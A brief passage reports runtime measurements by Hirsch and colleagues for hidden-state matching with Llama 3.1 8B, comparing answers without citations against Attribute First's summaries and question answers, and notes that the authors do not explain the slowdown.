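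Hidden-state matching can take longer with shorter prompts. Hirsch and colleagues timed it with Llama 3.1 8B, and it took 0.6 to 0.7 seconds on answers without citations. On Attribute First's output, where it had less text to search, it took 8.6 seconds for summaries and 54.1 seconds for answers to questions. They don't explain why it was slower.
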